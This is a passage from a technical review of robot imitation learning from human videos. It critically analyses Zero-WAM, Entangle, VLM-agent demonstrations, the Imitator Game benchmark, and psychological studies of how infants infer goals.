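where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the action $a$ and $o$ is the robot's observation. For the bread, this is zero. Now suppose that 95 of 100 training scenes with a brush, a block and a dustpan call for sweeping, and the other five call for putting the brush away. The video then removes only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about which task to do, compared with one bit if the two were equally common. A network that always sweeps is right 95% of the time in training. It fails when a woman films herself putting the brush away, although an unusual request like this is a good reason to film a demonstration at all.

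### Predicting further ahead

The robot's own recent movement can also provide a shortcut. *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a world-action model that predicts robot video and actions in short chunks. If the gripper has been moving towards the bread, it will probably keep doing so in the next chunk, whatever the human video shows. The model can therefore predict the next chunk well without using the human video.

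Zero-WAM's remedy is to make the model predict more distant chunks as well. While it generates chunk $i+1$, four extra modules predict the robot video at

$$j_k = i + 2 + 2(k-1), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 4$$

For chunk 10, these are chunks 11, 13, 15 and 17. The robot's recent movement is little help in predicting where it will be by chunk 17, so the human video becomes more useful. The extra modules receive the robot's earlier video and actions and the written instruction, but they can get information from the human video only through the main model's internal representation of the current chunk. The researchers remove the modules after training, so anything the modules learned from the video by themselves would be lost. They also hide the written instruction in 40% of the training examples that have a human video.

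On seven simulated tasks left out of the training in that simulator, the extra objective raised average success from 28.55% to 46.95%. A version trained on the same robot data with only written instructions reached 39.44%. The video model therefore did worse than the text model until the extra objective pushed it to use the video, and then it did better by only 7.5 points.

A real-robot test gives more direct evidence that Zero-WAM uses the video. The person in the video moved three objects in an arbitrary order, so the robot couldn't infer the order from the scene. Zero-WAM succeeded in 33.3% of 30 trials. LingBot-VA, an earlier world-action model, received detailed written descriptions instead of the video and succeeded in 10%. The two models also had different training, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the video alone.

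### Matching the human video to the robot's movements

Zero-WAM was trained on 74,200 pairs of robot recordings and generated videos of humans. Software made each video by converting the first frame of the robot recording into a scene with a person, then generating the rest from a text description. The recording and the video show the same task, but with different movements and timing. *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such pairs reduce the video to a coarse task label. If the person grasps the cup early by one path and the robot grasps it later by another, the network can't tell which part of the video corresponds to which action.

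Entangle uses 21,300 pairs of human and robot videos that match in time. The researchers made 16,000 of them by replacing the robot in existing recordings with a person, the reverse of Phantom's editing. An image editor draws human hands over the robot's arms in selected frames. A video generator then redraws the clip, taking the timing and the objects' paths from the complete robot recording. A vision-language model compares the two clips and rejects the pair if the new clip has leftover robot parts or a different sequence of events. For the other 5,300 pairs, people watched a robot recording and reenacted it in time with the playback, using their hands like grippers.

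Since the actions come from real robots, the training data contains no grasps that look successful in the video but would fail on a robot. But the people in these videos move like robots, so the pairs don't prepare the policy for ordinary demonstrations, in which people may work faster and use their fingers more.

At run time on the real robot, the policy receives a 2.4-second window of the human video and predicts the next 2.4 seconds of robot actions. The robot carries out some or all of these actions, and the window moves forward by the same amount of time, even if a grasp has failed. In HOST, Chen and colleagues instead position the window by estimated task progress.

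Matching the timing doesn't remove the shortcut by itself, because a policy can still recognise the task and produce a typical execution of it. The researchers therefore add a contrastive loss, which compares each prediction with several recordings of the same task:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} -\log \frac{\exp\left(-d(\hat{A}_i, A_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j \in G_i} \exp\left(-d(\hat{A}_i, A_j)/\tau\right)}$$

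$\hat{A}_i$ is the predicted action sequence, and $A_i$ is the recorded sequence that matches the video. $G_i$ contains every recording of that task in the current training batch, including the matching one. The distance $d$ is the mean squared difference, $\tau$ is 0.1, and $B$ is the set of examples with at least one alternative to compare against. The total training loss is the usual loss plus 0.05 times this term.

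Suppose an action sequence is a single number, $+0.5$ for going left around an obstacle and $-0.5$ for going right. The batch contains one recording of each, and the person in the video goes left. A policy that recognises the task but not the route may predict the average, 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. Its distance to each recording is then 0.25, and the contrastive loss is 0.69. If the policy predicts $+0.5$, the distances to the left and right recordings are 0 and 1, and the loss is almost zero. If it predicts $-0.5$, the loss is 10. The usual loss also favours the correct route, but it compares the prediction with only one recording. The contrastive loss adds a penalty when the prediction fits another execution equally well. Recognising the task alone doesn't reduce that penalty, because all the alternatives belong to the same task.

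### Tasks that the scene reveals

Xiang and colleagues tested Entangle on the same seven simulated tasks as Zero-WAM. They also trained a version that received no human video in the simulator. The tests used no written instructions, so this version's only inputs were the scene and the robot's state.

| Task | Zero-WAM | Entangle without video | Entangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on scale | 24.67% | 25.33% | 46.00% |
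| Seal on target | 47.00% | 56.33% | 91.67% |
| Open microwave | 59.00% | 19.67% | 27.33% |
| Stapler on pad | 69.14% | 57.67% | 86.67% |
| Bread in basket | 35.00% | 92.67% | 90.33% |
| Cup on coaster | 84.87% | 69.33% | 74.33% |
| Stack three blocks | 9.00% | 2.33% | 70.33% |
| Average | 46.95% | 46.19% | 69.52% |

The scene with the bread and basket reveals the task, so the video didn't help. Testing only on tasks like this couldn't distinguish a policy that follows videos from one that ignores them. In the block task, the robot has to put red at the bottom, green in the middle and blue on top, an order the scene doesn't reveal. Choosing one of the six possible orders at random would be right about 17% of the time. The version without a video did much worse than that, so it must often have failed to build a tower at all or favoured a wrong order.

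Entangle's 22.6-point lead over Zero-WAM probably comes partly from starting with a different pretrained model, MotuBrain. Even without a video, Entangle's model did about as well as Zero-WAM did with one. The 23.3-point gain over the version without a video is a better measure of its use of video, though a sentence giving the order of the blocks might have provided part of the same benefit. Entangle also used one fixed video per task, so its tests don't show whether a different video in the same scene would change what the robot does.

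Entangle's weakest result was on opening the microwave, where it succeeded less than half as often as Zero-WAM and slightly less often than LingBot-VA, which reached 29.33%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that loosely matched videos are good enough for short, single-stage actions. That could explain why Zero-WAM did well on this task, but not why Entangle did badly.

### Six tasks on a real robot

The researchers then tested Entangle on a two-armed Astribot S1 robot. The policy had never trained on any of the six complete tasks:

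- stacking three cubes in the demonstrated order
- tracing four letters with a computer mouse and clicking it five times
- folding and wringing a towel
- rearranging objects in an unusual way: tipping a block out of a dustpan, putting a pen in the dustpan, and laying a brush across the pen holder
- sweeping a block into a dustpan with a cup
- reaching a cup through the left-hand opening between obstacles

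Each score in the table is the average of ten trials, out of 100.

| Version | Cubes | Mouse | Towel | Unusual goals | Sweeping | Obstacles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Entangle | 92 | 96 | 76 | 91 | 84 | 62 | 83.5 |
| Without time-matched pairs | 76 | 26 | 7 | 35 | 66 | 38 | 41.3 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 89 | 53 | 83 | 79 | 64 | 20 | 64.7 |
| Only 2.4-second windows in training | 84 | 80 | 71 | 66 | 75 | 0 | 62.7 |
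| All 24 predicted actions before a new look | 89 | 71 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 28 | 61.3 |

These scores are points, not success rates. Each trial starts at 100 and loses points for each mistake, or scores zero if the robot makes no progress. A robot that does everything in the sweeping task except get the block into the dustpan still scores 90. In the cube task, any trial with some progress scores at least 60, so the 76 without matched pairs is less impressive than it looks. Most mistakes in the towel task deduct only five or ten points, so to score 7, the robot must have made no progress in almost every trial.

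Xiang and colleagues removed the time matching by replacing each training video with one from another episode of the same task. The policy could still often pick the right objects, but it could no longer wring the towel or trace the letters. This result may exaggerate the value of matching if they kept the contrastive loss, which would have trained the policy to distinguish executions using a video of the wrong one.

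Removing the contrastive loss hurt performance most on tasks that allowed several routes or movements. According to the paper, the policy drifted towards an average path that hit the obstacle, as in the left-and-right example. The cube score hardly changed, and the towel score rose by seven points, which could easily be chance in ten trials.

The last two rows of the table concern the length of the video window and how soon the robot takes new images. The complete system also trains on longer windows, and at run time it stops early and takes new images when attention to the video is low for the later actions. Without the longer windows, the policy couldn't connect the detour to the cup at the end of it.

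More data helped throughout. The starting model scored zero on every task with none of the time-matched pairs, and the mean score was 40.8 with 10% of them. The policy needed 10% to 25% of the pairs to learn the order of the cubes, the unusual destinations and the use of a cup for sweeping, and 50% to 100% to learn to wring the towel and keep to the required route. It apparently learned which outcome to aim for from much less data than it needed to reproduce a motion.

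### Close copying that fails

A policy can also follow the video closely and still fail at the task. In one of Entangle's example videos, a person lifts a cloth, moves it in a circle and tosses it towards a picture frame. The policy trained with the contrastive loss matched the wrist rotation more closely, but the cloth didn't fly when the gripper opened. The policy trained without the loss made only part of the circle but tossed the cloth successfully.

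Another video shows a person wiping the back of a picture frame while holding it steady with one hand. With the contrastive loss, the robot supported the frame throughout, then withdrew its arms as the person had done and snagged the frame on a gripper. Without the loss, it let go of the frame early and wiped near the edge with no support. The run that copied the person more closely kept the useful step of supporting the frame, and had trouble only when the robot withdrew its arms.

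In one example, Xiang and colleagues showed a robot a video of a person passing a pen from her right hand to her left and putting it in a holder. The table in front of the robot was empty. The robot closed its right gripper, brought the two grippers together, opened the right one, and later opened the left one where the holder would have been. Xiang and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the policy follows the video. But if the goal was to put a pen in a holder, the robot copied the person's motion without achieving it.

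The single handover run shows that the policy can complete a sequence of movements without anything to hold. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that the contrastive loss is responsible, since the paper doesn't include an empty-table run without the loss. The system's design suggests another explanation. The video window moves forward as time passes, and every training video contains the same objects as its robot recording, so the policy never had an example in which the right response to a missing pen was to stop.

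The cloth runs are even weaker evidence. Each prediction starts from random noise, so the same policy could behave differently on the next attempt. The two runs also used cloths of different colours. If both versions tossed the cloth successfully half the time, a pair of single runs would produce this pattern one time in four. Repeating each condition twenty or thirty times and scoring the wrist motion and the toss separately would show whether closer copying makes the toss worse.

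### When the motion is part of the task

Whatever the toss rate turns out to be, the examples show that the final arrangement of objects doesn't fully specify some tasks, and more trials won't change that. When a person wrings a towel, the task is to twist it. A robot that picks up the towel and puts it down reaches roughly the same final arrangement without doing what the person asked for. The route also matters in the obstacle task, where a robot that reaches the cup through another opening loses 30 points even if it touches nothing.

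The circle before the toss is harder to classify because the clip doesn't show the person's reason for it. It might be part of a dance, a way of building up speed, or something she simply felt like doing. The robot that skipped half of the circle did better if she only wanted the cloth to land near the frame, but worse if she was teaching a routine.

The people scoring Entangle knew which details counted because they had a written list of deductions, but the robot had only the video. Someone who passes an obstacle on the left may be following a rule, or may have found that side easier that day. A robot that assumes the left was just easier will go right when the right side is clear, and lose points for it.

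The contrastive loss can't identify which features the person intended, because it treats every difference between two executions the same way. If two recordings of a toss differ only in how far the wrist turned, the loss pushes the policy to reproduce the turn. The loss's weight controls how strongly the policy copies all distinctive details, so a weight that keeps the robot on a required route may be too high for a toss. The policy would need to infer the intended features, or someone would have to specify them.

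### Demonstrations for vision-language agents

Designers can write such advice directly when a vision-language agent controls the robot. The agent is a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that takes in camera images and calls software tools to move the robot. Its weights stay fixed, and it receives a demonstration as images and text alongside its other instructions.

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tells the agent to preserve the side of contact, the roles of the two arms and the order of the stages, but to adapt positions to the current scene and to put the user's current goal ahead of the demonstration. This default is sensible, but the researchers wrote it; the agent didn't infer it from the video. It would probably preserve the order of steps even when the order didn't matter.

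GPT-6 Astra received six to eight frames from a video of a person picking up a red towel or a notebook. On each task, the robot succeeded in two of three attempts with the video and none of three without it. The sample is tiny. If the video made no difference, all four successes would fall in the video group about 3% of the time. With the video, the average number of decisions per attempt also fell, from 96.3 to 76.7 for the towel and from 94.0 to 66.7 for the notebook. The frames show a way of grasping a flat, floppy object that the agent apparently didn't find by itself.

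For finer tasks, the demonstrations were recordings of a teleoperated robot. The agent unscrewed a bottle cap in none of three attempts without a demonstration, two of three with images, and all three with images and the recorded actions. It never removed and reinserted a plug with images alone. With recorded actions added, the paper reports two successes out of three in its table but none in its text, so that result is weak evidence.

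Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that a demonstration can also make the same model worse. They compared 340 simulated trials with and without a robot demonstration recorded in a different layout of the same task.

| What GPT-6 Astra received | Success |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 22.9% |
| Images and gripper poses | 17.9% |
| The same movement described in text | 12.9% |

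The drop with images could be due to chance, but the drop with text probably isn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have copied positions that were correct only in the other layout. They also suggest that it already understood the tasks and failed because it lacked precision. The standard prompt supports the second idea, because it already describes each task and its scoring stages in words. On tasks the model had never completed without a demonstration, it succeeded in only two of 150 trials with images and in none with text.

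A demonstration seems to help when it supplies something the agent lacks, such as a way to grasp a towel, and to add little when the agent already knows what to do but can't do it accurately. The two studies differ too much to prove this, since one used human videos on real robots and the other used robot recordings in simulation.

The amount of the demonstration shown at once also matters. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets GPT-6 Astra browse a recording instead of reading it all at once. Before acting, the agent sees 16 key images and a written list of phases. During the task, it can open a clip of up to 20 frames that shows only the grasp or release it is working on. A separate VLA handles difficult contacts. The demonstrations were recordings of teleoperated robots, and all the tests ran in simulation.

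On long tasks with the objects moved to new positions, the agent succeeded in 72% of episodes when it had only its written notes from earlier attempts. Key images raised this to 74%, the whole video lowered it to 66%, and clips that the agent could request raised it to 84%. The clip method was tested on 50 episodes, so its 12-point gain over notes alone is uncertain. But the clips also did better than the whole video, even though both came from the same recording, so the way the agent receives a demonstration probably matters.

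In one episode, the robot closed its gripper on top of a coffee pot and failed to lift it. The agent opened the clip of the grasp, where the demonstrator's gripper held the pot by its handle, and then found the handle in its own camera image. Bao and colleagues read the agent's messages before 100 clip viewings and found that 68 of the viewings followed a failed step. Rewatching didn't always help. Failed episodes averaged 21.2 clip viewings, compared with 4.3 in successful ones, and in them the agent kept returning to a grasp or a door that the robot couldn't manage.

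Bao and colleagues also changed the goals of the long tasks, so that parts of the demonstration no longer matched the goal. Providing clips on demand raised success on these modified tasks from 85% to 90%, but the researchers told the agent which parts to ignore, so it didn't have to work that out itself.

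## Testing whether robots reach the same purpose with different objects

*The Imitator Game*, a benchmark released in August 2026, changes the objects in front of the robot and measures whether it can still do what the person in the video was trying to do. The robot gets no guidance on which parts of the demonstration to ignore.

Suppose the video shows a person filling a cup from a teapot. The benchmark has four levels:

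| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same teapot and cup in the same places | The same movement |
| L1 | The same teapot and cup, with the cup moved across the table | The same full cup |
| L2 | A glass teapot and a mug with a handle | Tea poured from this teapot into this mug |
| L3 | A tap and no teapot | A drink, by whatever means the scene allows |

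At L0 the robot only has to copy the motion, while at L1 it has to achieve the same outcome. At L3 only the purpose stays the same, because the robot has to bring the cup to the tap instead of tilting a pot. The researchers' examples of L3 include driving in a nail with a stone when there is no hammer.

They describe a scene as

$$S = (\{O_i\}, P), \qquad O_i = (A_i, G_i, C_i)$$

where $P$ is the arrangement of the objects, and each object $O_i$ has an appearance $A_i$, a shape $G_i$ and a category $C_i$. L1 changes only $P$. L2 changes $A$ and sometimes $G$, while L3 changes $C$ and with it the other two, because a tap doesn't look like a teapot and has a different shape. Object positions also vary slightly from trial to trial, so a robot can't pass even L0 by replaying a fixed path.

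L3 depends on someone deciding what the purpose was. If the person was showing how to serve tea, a robot that serves a cup of tap water has failed. Huang and colleagues give a related example of a robot that puts an object in the right place but violates a requirement to hold it by the handle. The benchmark has no L3 version of six tasks because a substitution would have been ill-defined or dangerous, as with pouring a laboratory reagent.

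### The dataset and the competing policies

The accompanying dataset, IG-10K, contains over 20,000 paired human and robot episodes of more than 50 tasks, set in places such as homes, restaurants and hospitals. A little over half of the robot recordings come from a real two-armed robot that people controlled through virtual reality, and the rest come from a simulated robot following scripted paths. The simulated episodes reuse the videos of real people, so the video and the robot's scene look less alike than in the real-robot episodes.

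The researchers compared nine models in fifteen variants. Four are VLAs: OpenVLA, RDT-1B, GR00T-N1.6 and π0.5. Two, XSkill and UniSkill, use skill codes. The remaining three, ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, are imitation-learning policies that the researchers adapted to take a video as input. They paired each of these three policies with three different encoders, networks that turn four frames of the video into a list of 256 numbers before the robot moves.

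The VLAs received a detailed caption instead of the video. The caption lists the steps for each arm, describes the task and states its intent. People and a vision-language model wrote the captions, and a person checked each one. The VLAs are therefore given the purpose in words, while the other policies have to infer it from the video. But all four levels of a task use the same human video, so the caption presumably still describes a teapot when the robot is facing a tap.

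The test used five tasks from the training set and five unseen ones. The training tasks, which include stirring with a thin spoon and hanging a mug on a rack, are harder than the unseen ones, which include putting a remote control in a box and pouring from a kettle. Harder movements therefore can't explain a lower score on the unseen tasks.

The researchers trained three versions of each model, on 15, 30 and 45 tasks from IG-10K, and most of the published scores are averages over the three. On the unseen tasks, they tested each model without further training (zero-shot) and after fine-tuning on ten robot demonstrations per task. They also trained a version on the ten demonstrations alone.

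Software scored the simulated trials. For pouring, it checked that enough liquid was in the cup and that little had spilled. Ten volunteers scored the real robot's trials. Each screen showed the human video beside two attempts, and the volunteer judged whether each attempt had succeeded, rated its quality from 0 to 10 and picked the better one. The volunteers didn't know which model or level they were watching. In simulation, where the researchers used both methods, the human and automatic success rates had a correlation of 0.86.

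### The drop at L3

These are the success rates on the real robot for the unseen tasks, after fine-tuning:

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

The researchers conclude that current policies can work with a new arrangement or a different-looking cup, but not with an object that has to be used in another way. The averages fit that conclusion, though XSkill accounts for about two thirds of the drop between L2 and L3. The other three models together fell from 33% to 29%. With 225 attempts at each level, that difference could easily be due to chance.

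The seen tasks provide stronger evidence of the drop. The average stayed at 54–55% from L0 to L2, then fell to 39% at L3. This time XSkill lost only 6 points, while the other three models fell from about 51% to 33%. L3 therefore seems harder, but which models' scores fall most depends on the tasks.

These scores are harder to interpret because the policies had already been trained on the substitutions. For every seen task, the training data had 50 demonstrations at each level, including L3. For the unseen tasks, all four levels received equal supervision and the ten demonstrations were not divided among them, which implies that the robot also trained on demonstrations with the substitute objects. In the teapot example, people would already have steered the robot through filling a cup at the tap. The L3 scores therefore show how well the robot carries out a substitution that somebody else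 worked out.

The zero-shot trials are a better test of whether a robot can find a substitution by itself, and the drop at L3 doesn't appear in them. Averaged over the four models and three training sets, success on the real robot was 21% at L0, 21% at L1, 17% at L2 and 22% at L3. These results don't support the claim that functional substitution is the decisive barrier, but they don't show that the robots understood the purpose either. About four in five attempts failed at every level, many probably at the grasp, before the substitution made any difference. Volunteers may also be more lenient when they have no exact end state to compare with.

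In simulation, L2 was the hardest level, with success rates on seen tasks of 62%, 57%, 48% and 63% from L0 to L3. The researchers give two reasons. They had also switched which arm does the task at L2, and the simulated robot can often handle a substitute object much as it handled the original. The results for individual tasks fit the first reason. In a fruit-cutting task, ACT succeeded in every trial at L0, L1 and L3, and in none at L2. The conclusion about L3 therefore rests on the real-robot results.

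### Zero-shot scores in simulation and reality

The paper's abstract puts zero-shot success on unseen tasks below 13% for every model. That figure describes the simulated trials, where the best variant, VQ-BeT with an encoder called DINOv2, reached 13%. On the real robot, XSkill averaged 29% and ACT 26%. Success also rose with the number of training tasks:

| Model | 15 training tasks | 45 training tasks |
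|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 24% | 33% |
| ACT | 22% | 30% |
| Diffusion Policy | 19% | 25% |
| π0.5 (caption) | about 4% | about 4% |

Nobody has established why the real robot did better. Volunteers judged one set of trials and software scored the other, and a correlation between their scores doesn't rule out that one was stricter. The two robots also learned from different kinds of recordings, and in simulation the policy had to relate a video of a real table to a rendered table.

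### Whether the policies use the video

The results for the bread and basket showed that a policy can succeed by recognising the task from the scene. Xiang and colleagues used one fixed video per task, so their test couldn't show whether a different video would change the robot's behaviour. *The Imitator Game* tests this in simulation by pairing the scene from a seen task with a video of another task.

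ACT's success rate fell from 81% to 31% when the new video showed a similar task, and to 30% when it showed an unrelated one. Diffusion Policy's fell from 67% to 3% and 0%, respectively. With a video of a similar task, XSkill's fell from 79% to 31%, and that of π0.5, which received the wrong caption, fell from 73% to 15%. All four depend on the demonstration. ACT and XSkill still did the original task in almost a third of trials, so they must also get some information from the scene.

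This doesn't show what a policy takes from the right video. A policy that uses the video only to identify one of its 45 training tasks would also fail when given the wrong video. It could still do well at L3 on a seen task by recognising "the pouring task", detecting the tap and repeating what it was trained to do there.

### Videos compared with captions

The abstract also states that models given human video outperform models given captions. The simulated results show how far that holds:

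| Model | Input | Seen tasks | Unseen, ten demonstrations only | Unseen, IG-10K and ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT with DINOv2 | Video | 81% | 76% | 84% |
| XSkill | Video | 79% | 35% | 73% |
| Diffusion Policy with VideoMAE | Video | 14% | 9% | 36% |
| π0.5 | Caption | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | Caption | 51% | 21% | 67% |
| OpenVLA | Caption | 29% | 14% | 20% |

Video led on the seen tasks, while π0.5 led after few-shot training, by one point over ACT in the last column. Scores differ much more within each group than between the leaders. For example, Diffusion Policy scored 67% on the seen tasks with DINOv2 instead of VideoMAE. The models differ in design, size and earlier training as well as input, so the table can't isolate the effect of replacing a video with a caption.

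On the real robot, fine-tuned π0.5 averaged 36% across the four levels, about the same as ACT's 35% but well below XSkill's 49%. Video's lead was clearest in the zero-shot trials, where π0.5 stayed at about 4%. In those trials, the robot's arms often jittered, its grippers closed too early, and the left gripper sometimes failed to close. Information lost in the caption probably doesn't explain all of these failures.

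The researchers checked the quality of the captions by giving π0.5 descriptions written entirely by people, and its success on seen tasks changed by only one point. They didn't try other styles, such as a short sentence. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) trained policies with four kinds of detailed caption and found that the kind of caption matters as much as having one, so a different style might have changed π0.5's results.

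In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing versions of the same model, π0.5, with different inputs. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks and videos of six people. One version received captions that a vision-language model had written from the videos, and two others received video frames, either evenly spaced or chosen as key moments. Averaged over the ten tasks, the caption version succeeded in 19% of trials and each video version in about 50%. With irrelevant objects on the table, the averages fell to 16% and 44%.

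That is good evidence for video, but it doesn't show that captions necessarily lose so much information. A correct sentence should be enough to distinguish "close the drawer" from nine other tasks, yet the caption version put a bowl on a plate in only 1.7% of trials. SeeDo, which also turns the video into language but then passes it to a planner, succeeded in 71%, more than either video version (32% and 47%). The video versions did better than SeeDo when irrelevant objects were present. The caption version may have done poorly because of inaccurate or inconsistent captions, or how π0.5 learned to use them, as well as details that language leaves out.

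UniSkill's results also differ between the two benchmarks. It succeeded in 75% of trials on the seen tasks of *The Imitator Game*, but in only 11% on average in Gu and colleagues' tests without irrelevant objects. The tasks and training data differ, and both teams had to adapt the method to their own robots. A model's score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the other.

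### Failures of understanding and failures of control

A robot can fail at L3 because it doesn't identify the tap as a suitable substitute, or because it does but can't hold the cup under the tap. The researchers describe the failed real-world trials in an appendix, and most of the failures they saw involved poor control.

ACT and Diffusion Policy often followed the right order of steps but closed the gripper before reaching the object, stopped too high above it or released it at the wrong moment. XSkill usually followed the demonstrated order on seen tasks, but on unseen ones it sometimes failed to lift an object high enough or release it at the target. Thin spoons slipped out of the gripper, and robots picked up mugs but didn't raise them to the height of the rack. Such errors occurred even when no object had been substituted, and a better understanding of the person's purpose wouldn't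 have prevented them.

The results on the remote-control task come closest to showing a failure of understanding. Several policies could find and pick up the remote, and often did reasonably well from L0 to L2. At L3, where another container replaced the box, they sometimes put the remote in the wrong place. This could happen because a policy had learned "put it in the box" without learning that the box's purpose was to hold the remote, or because it had identified the new container but aimed badly. In other L3 trials, the robot didn't lift the remote high enough or dropped it on the way, which looks more like a failure to adjust the movement to the new container.

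Physical Intelligence counted the errors of each kind for its co-trained policies, but the appendix doesn't, so the proportion due to misunderstanding is unknown. One small clue is that π0.5's success rate fell from 37% to 28% between L2 and L3, even though its caption stated the intent. If that drop isn't chance, stating the intent wasn't enough to prevent it, although the rest of the caption described the original objects and may have misled the model.

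An extra condition would help to separate the two causes. The researchers could film a person using the substitute object in the robot's own scene, for instance filling the cup at the tap, and give the robot that video so that it wouldn't have to work out the substitution itself. If its success rate rose to the level of L0, the original failures came mostly from not finding the substitution. If the rate stayed near 29%, the tap was harder to use than the teapot.

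### Whether more data would be enough

The researchers conclude that imitation of purpose is unlikely to emerge merely from enlarging the dataset or the part of the network that produces actions. Their most relevant evidence comes from the fine-tuned policies on the real robot, averaged over four models:

| Training tasks | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 34% | 35% | 31% | 23% |
| 30 | 44% | 45% | 37% | 28% |
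| 45 | 48% | 45% | 49% | 36% |

L3 stayed 10 to 14 points behind the average of the other levels, so tripling the number of tasks didn't close the gap, which supports the researchers' view. But L3 also rose by 13 points and showed no sign of levelling off. With 45 training tasks, the policies did slightly better at L3 than they had at L0 with 15. Three data points are too few to tell whether the gap would remain at 500 tasks. Physical Intelligence's policies gained nothing from human video until their robot training was varied enough, which is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from small datasets.

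The design also restricted what more data could achieve. For the VLAs and the adapted imitation policies, the researchers froze the large network that interprets the caption or video and trained mainly the part that produces actions. If the frozen network represents a teapot and a tap as unrelated objects, more demonstrations can't change that representation and can only train the action network to compensate. In early runs, unfreezing these networks brought comparable gains for models with videos and models with captions, so freezing them probably didn't favour either kind of model. But the experiment increased the data while holding fixed a part of the system that might have learned what different objects have in common. It also didn't compare larger and smaller versions of the same action network, so the second half of the conclusion has even less support.

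The small number of substitutions is another weakness. Each task has only one substitute object at L3, and the table above covers five tasks, with five real trials for each model, task, level and training set. If one of the five substitutes is slippery or awkward to reach, it lowers the whole L3 column, and repeating the trials wouldn't reveal the problem. Testing ten substitutes per task would show whether robots struggle with substitution in general or with a few particular objects.

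The researchers also kept the embodiment gap roughly constant. A person can turn a stiff tap with her fingers, while a gripper may slip, so a substitution that is obvious to the demonstrator can be impractical for the robot. A robotic hand, or a gripper using a different substitute, might do better on the same task. The benchmark can't separate the effect of the embodiment gap from the effect of changing the object.

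None of the nine models was designed for this test, so the researchers adapted them all. Several reduce the demonstration to a caption or a short list of numbers before the robot starts to move, which may record that the person poured something but not why. The researchers suggest keeping the video available as evidence of the person's purpose and having the robot infer the goal explicitly or look for objects that could serve it. They did not test any policy that does this. They also did not test HOST or the vision-language agents, which can consult the demonstration while the robot works.

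## Inferring the goal and checking the outcome

A robot that explicitly infers a person's goal from a video has to choose between several goals that fit the same video, then check whether its own attempt has reached the one it chose. Psychologists have studied for decades how young children infer which goal a person is pursuing.

### What infants and children copy

In *Understanding the intentions of others*, Meltzoff (1995) let 18-month-old infants watch an adult try and fail to complete acts such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell. The adult pulled at its ends, but one hand slipped off and the dumbbell stayed in one piece. Meltzoff divided 40 infants into four groups and gave each infant five objects. Infants who had seen only failed attempts completed about four of the five acts, as many as infants who had seen the adult succeed. Infants in the two control groups completed about one. In a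 second experiment, a mechanical device made the same slipping movements. About 60% of infants pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a person, compared with 10% after watching the device.

Nobody had shown these infants the finished act, so they weren't copying its outcome. A robot that reproduces the final state in the video would leave the dumbbell in one piece.

In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. One group saw her do this while her hands were occupied holding a blanket around her shoulders, and the other saw her do it with her hands free on the table. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket. The researchers concluded that the infants took the adult's situation into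 account. An adult with free hands could have used them, so she probably had a reason for using her head.

Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011) challenged this interpretation in *Imitation in infancy*. When the adult's hands were free, she rested them on the table beside the lamp, as infants do to support themselves when they lean forward. When she was holding the blanket, she leaned forward without support, which is hard for a 14-month-old. The infants may therefore have copied the movement when their bodies could match it. When Paulus and colleagues varied how easily infants could match the action and how sensible it looked, ease of matching mattered more. If this explanation is right, the infants didn't need to reason about goals, much like a robot that copies whatever retargeting can reproduce.

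Older children sometimes copy steps that do nothing. In a 2005 study, Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some of the steps were useless, but this was visible only when the box was transparent. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless steps, while three- and four-year-olds kept copying them. The children may have assumed that an adult who does something deliberately has a reason, even if they can't see it. That assumption helps when learning customs such as table manners, but it works poorly for getting things out of boxes. The experiments therefore don't provide a single rule that engineers could build into a robot.

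### Weighing the possible goals

The inference that Gergely and colleagues attributed to infants can be written as

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{video}) \propto P(\text{video} \mid \text{goal, body, situation})\;P(\text{goal})$$

The last factor is the probability of the goal before anyone watched the video. The other factor on the right is the probability that someone with that goal, body and circumstances would act as the person in the video did.

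Suppose a person shuts a kitchen drawer with her hip. She may only want the drawer shut, or she may be showing how to shut it with a hip. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Before the video | Uses hip if hands full | Uses hip if hands free | After the video, hands full | After the video, hands free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
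| Shut with the hip | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

If her hands are full, the two products are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the probability of "drawer shut" is 88%. If her hands are free, the products are 0.045 and 0.095, and the probability falls to 32%. Her movement and the drawer's final position are the same in both cases. A system that keeps only the hip or the drawer can't distinguish them because it discards whether she was carrying anything.

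The answer also depends on the starting probabilities. If "drawer shut" had started at 0.99, its probability would still be 0.84 after the video in which the person's hands are free. Even a correct inference that the hip matters doesn't settle what the robot should do, because a robot arm has no hip.

### Separating intended effects from side effects

In *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019) use a motion planner to estimate such probabilities. Their videos show people cooking in a mock kitchen. In one example, a person moves a cracker box into the storage area, then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the box in storage, or she may have moved it only because it was in the bowl's way.

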